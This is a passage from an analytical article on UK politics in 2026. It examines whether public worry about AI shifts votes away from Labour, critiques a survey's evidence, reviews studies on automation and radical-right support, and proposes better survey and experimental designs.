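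Values would also explain why so few Labour voters went to Reform. Green and Miori (2026) divide the parties into a left bloc (Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens, Plaid Cymru and the SNP) and a right bloc (the Conservatives and Reform). They find that between the 2024 election and April 2026, people switched parties far more than before but mostly stayed within their bloc, as a worried Labour voter does by moving to the Greens.

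### What happened when Labour changed leader

Labour's recovery since July 2026 is another test of whether concern about AI changes votes. According to More in Common's *Where next for Reform UK?* (2026), Labour held only 44% of the left-wing vote at its lowest point. By September, Labour had regained ground on the left, and Reform had lost its hold on the right because the Conservatives had revived and Restore Britain had grown.

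Polls showed growing worry about AI during the same months. If that worry were a major reason voters had left Labour, the party should have found it harder to recover. Burnham's warnings about AI might have brought worried voters back, but there are simpler explanations, such as his lead over Farage on perceived competence. In August, Ipsos found that 36% of people thought Burnham would make the most capable prime minister, while 15% chose Farage.

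The recovery is also hard to explain with the discontent theory, because most people were still dissatisfied with the government. Discontent may make people willing to leave a party, but who leads the parties seems to affect which one they switch to.

### Automation and voting

Research on earlier technology gives some support to Stone's general idea. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It estimated each person's exposure to robots from the kind of job that someone with the same background would have had before robots spread, how easily a machine could do that job, and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after controlling for attitudes such as hostility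 to immigrants. Regional averages hid this pattern, which is another reason not to rely on Stone's four regions.

*Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) combined a UK panel study with figures on computer investment in each industry from 1997 to 2017. It found that educated workers in industries that were going digital did better economically and became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or the party in power.

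Both studies measure what happened to people's work, not whether they worried about it. AI may also affect different voters from industrial robots, which mostly replaced factory workers. In Britain, graduates are more likely than other workers to fear that AI will replace them, and only 9% of graduates who named a party supported Reform. If graduates do lose their jobs to AI, the Greens could gain more than the radical right.

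### Whether worried people are more politically active

People who want regulation are more politically active than those who don't, according to Stone. In the previous year, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, and about a quarter had contacted their MP. 45% of Market Optimists and 53% of the Uncertain Middle had taken no political action.

These figures compare mindsets, which don't closely match views on regulation. Most Market Optimists, for example, also want strong AI laws. The petitions could have been about any issue, such as hospital closures or Gaza. Pragmatic Sceptics are also the most middle-class mindset, and middle-class people tend to take part in politics more.

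Stone also warns politicians that people who want strong regulation "will punish you if you do not deliver". The survey shows that many of them are willing to write to an MP, but not that they would change their vote over AI. The issue's low ranking suggests that few would. Their activity matters more for lobbying, since a few hundred letters can get an MP's attention even if no votes change.

### What data would settle the question

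Stone could test part of his theory with the answers he already has. Among people who left Labour, he could estimate:

chance of choosing Reform over the Greens = baseline + a × (worried about AI) + b × (distrusts the government) + c × (worried and distrustful) + political values + age, education and other traits

If distrust makes people switch to Reform regardless of what they think of AI, b will be positive and c will be close to zero. If Stone is right that distrust changes how worry about AI affects people's votes, c will be positive. He would have too few switchers for a precise estimate, but the result would be more useful than a comparison of four regions.

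To find out whether worry about AI makes people leave a party, researchers would need to interview supporters before they leave. They could then check whether worried supporters were more likely to have left by the next interview than unworried supporters with similar finances, views on immigration and opinions of the party's leader. Re-interviewing the 400 or so loyal Labour voters in the UK AI Compass would be a start. But even if all of them replied and about a fifth had left, the margin of error on the difference in leaving rates between worried and unworried people would be around 11 percentage points. Adding a question on AI to the British Election Study, which is much larger, would give a better answer.

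An experiment could measure how much support parties would gain by promising strict AI laws. Respondents would choose between pairs of invented candidates whose positions on AI, immigration, taxes and the NHS varied at random. If promising strict AI laws raised a candidate's support by one percentage point and promising to cut NHS waiting lists raised it by ten, AI would have little influence on how people vote, even though most voters worry about it.
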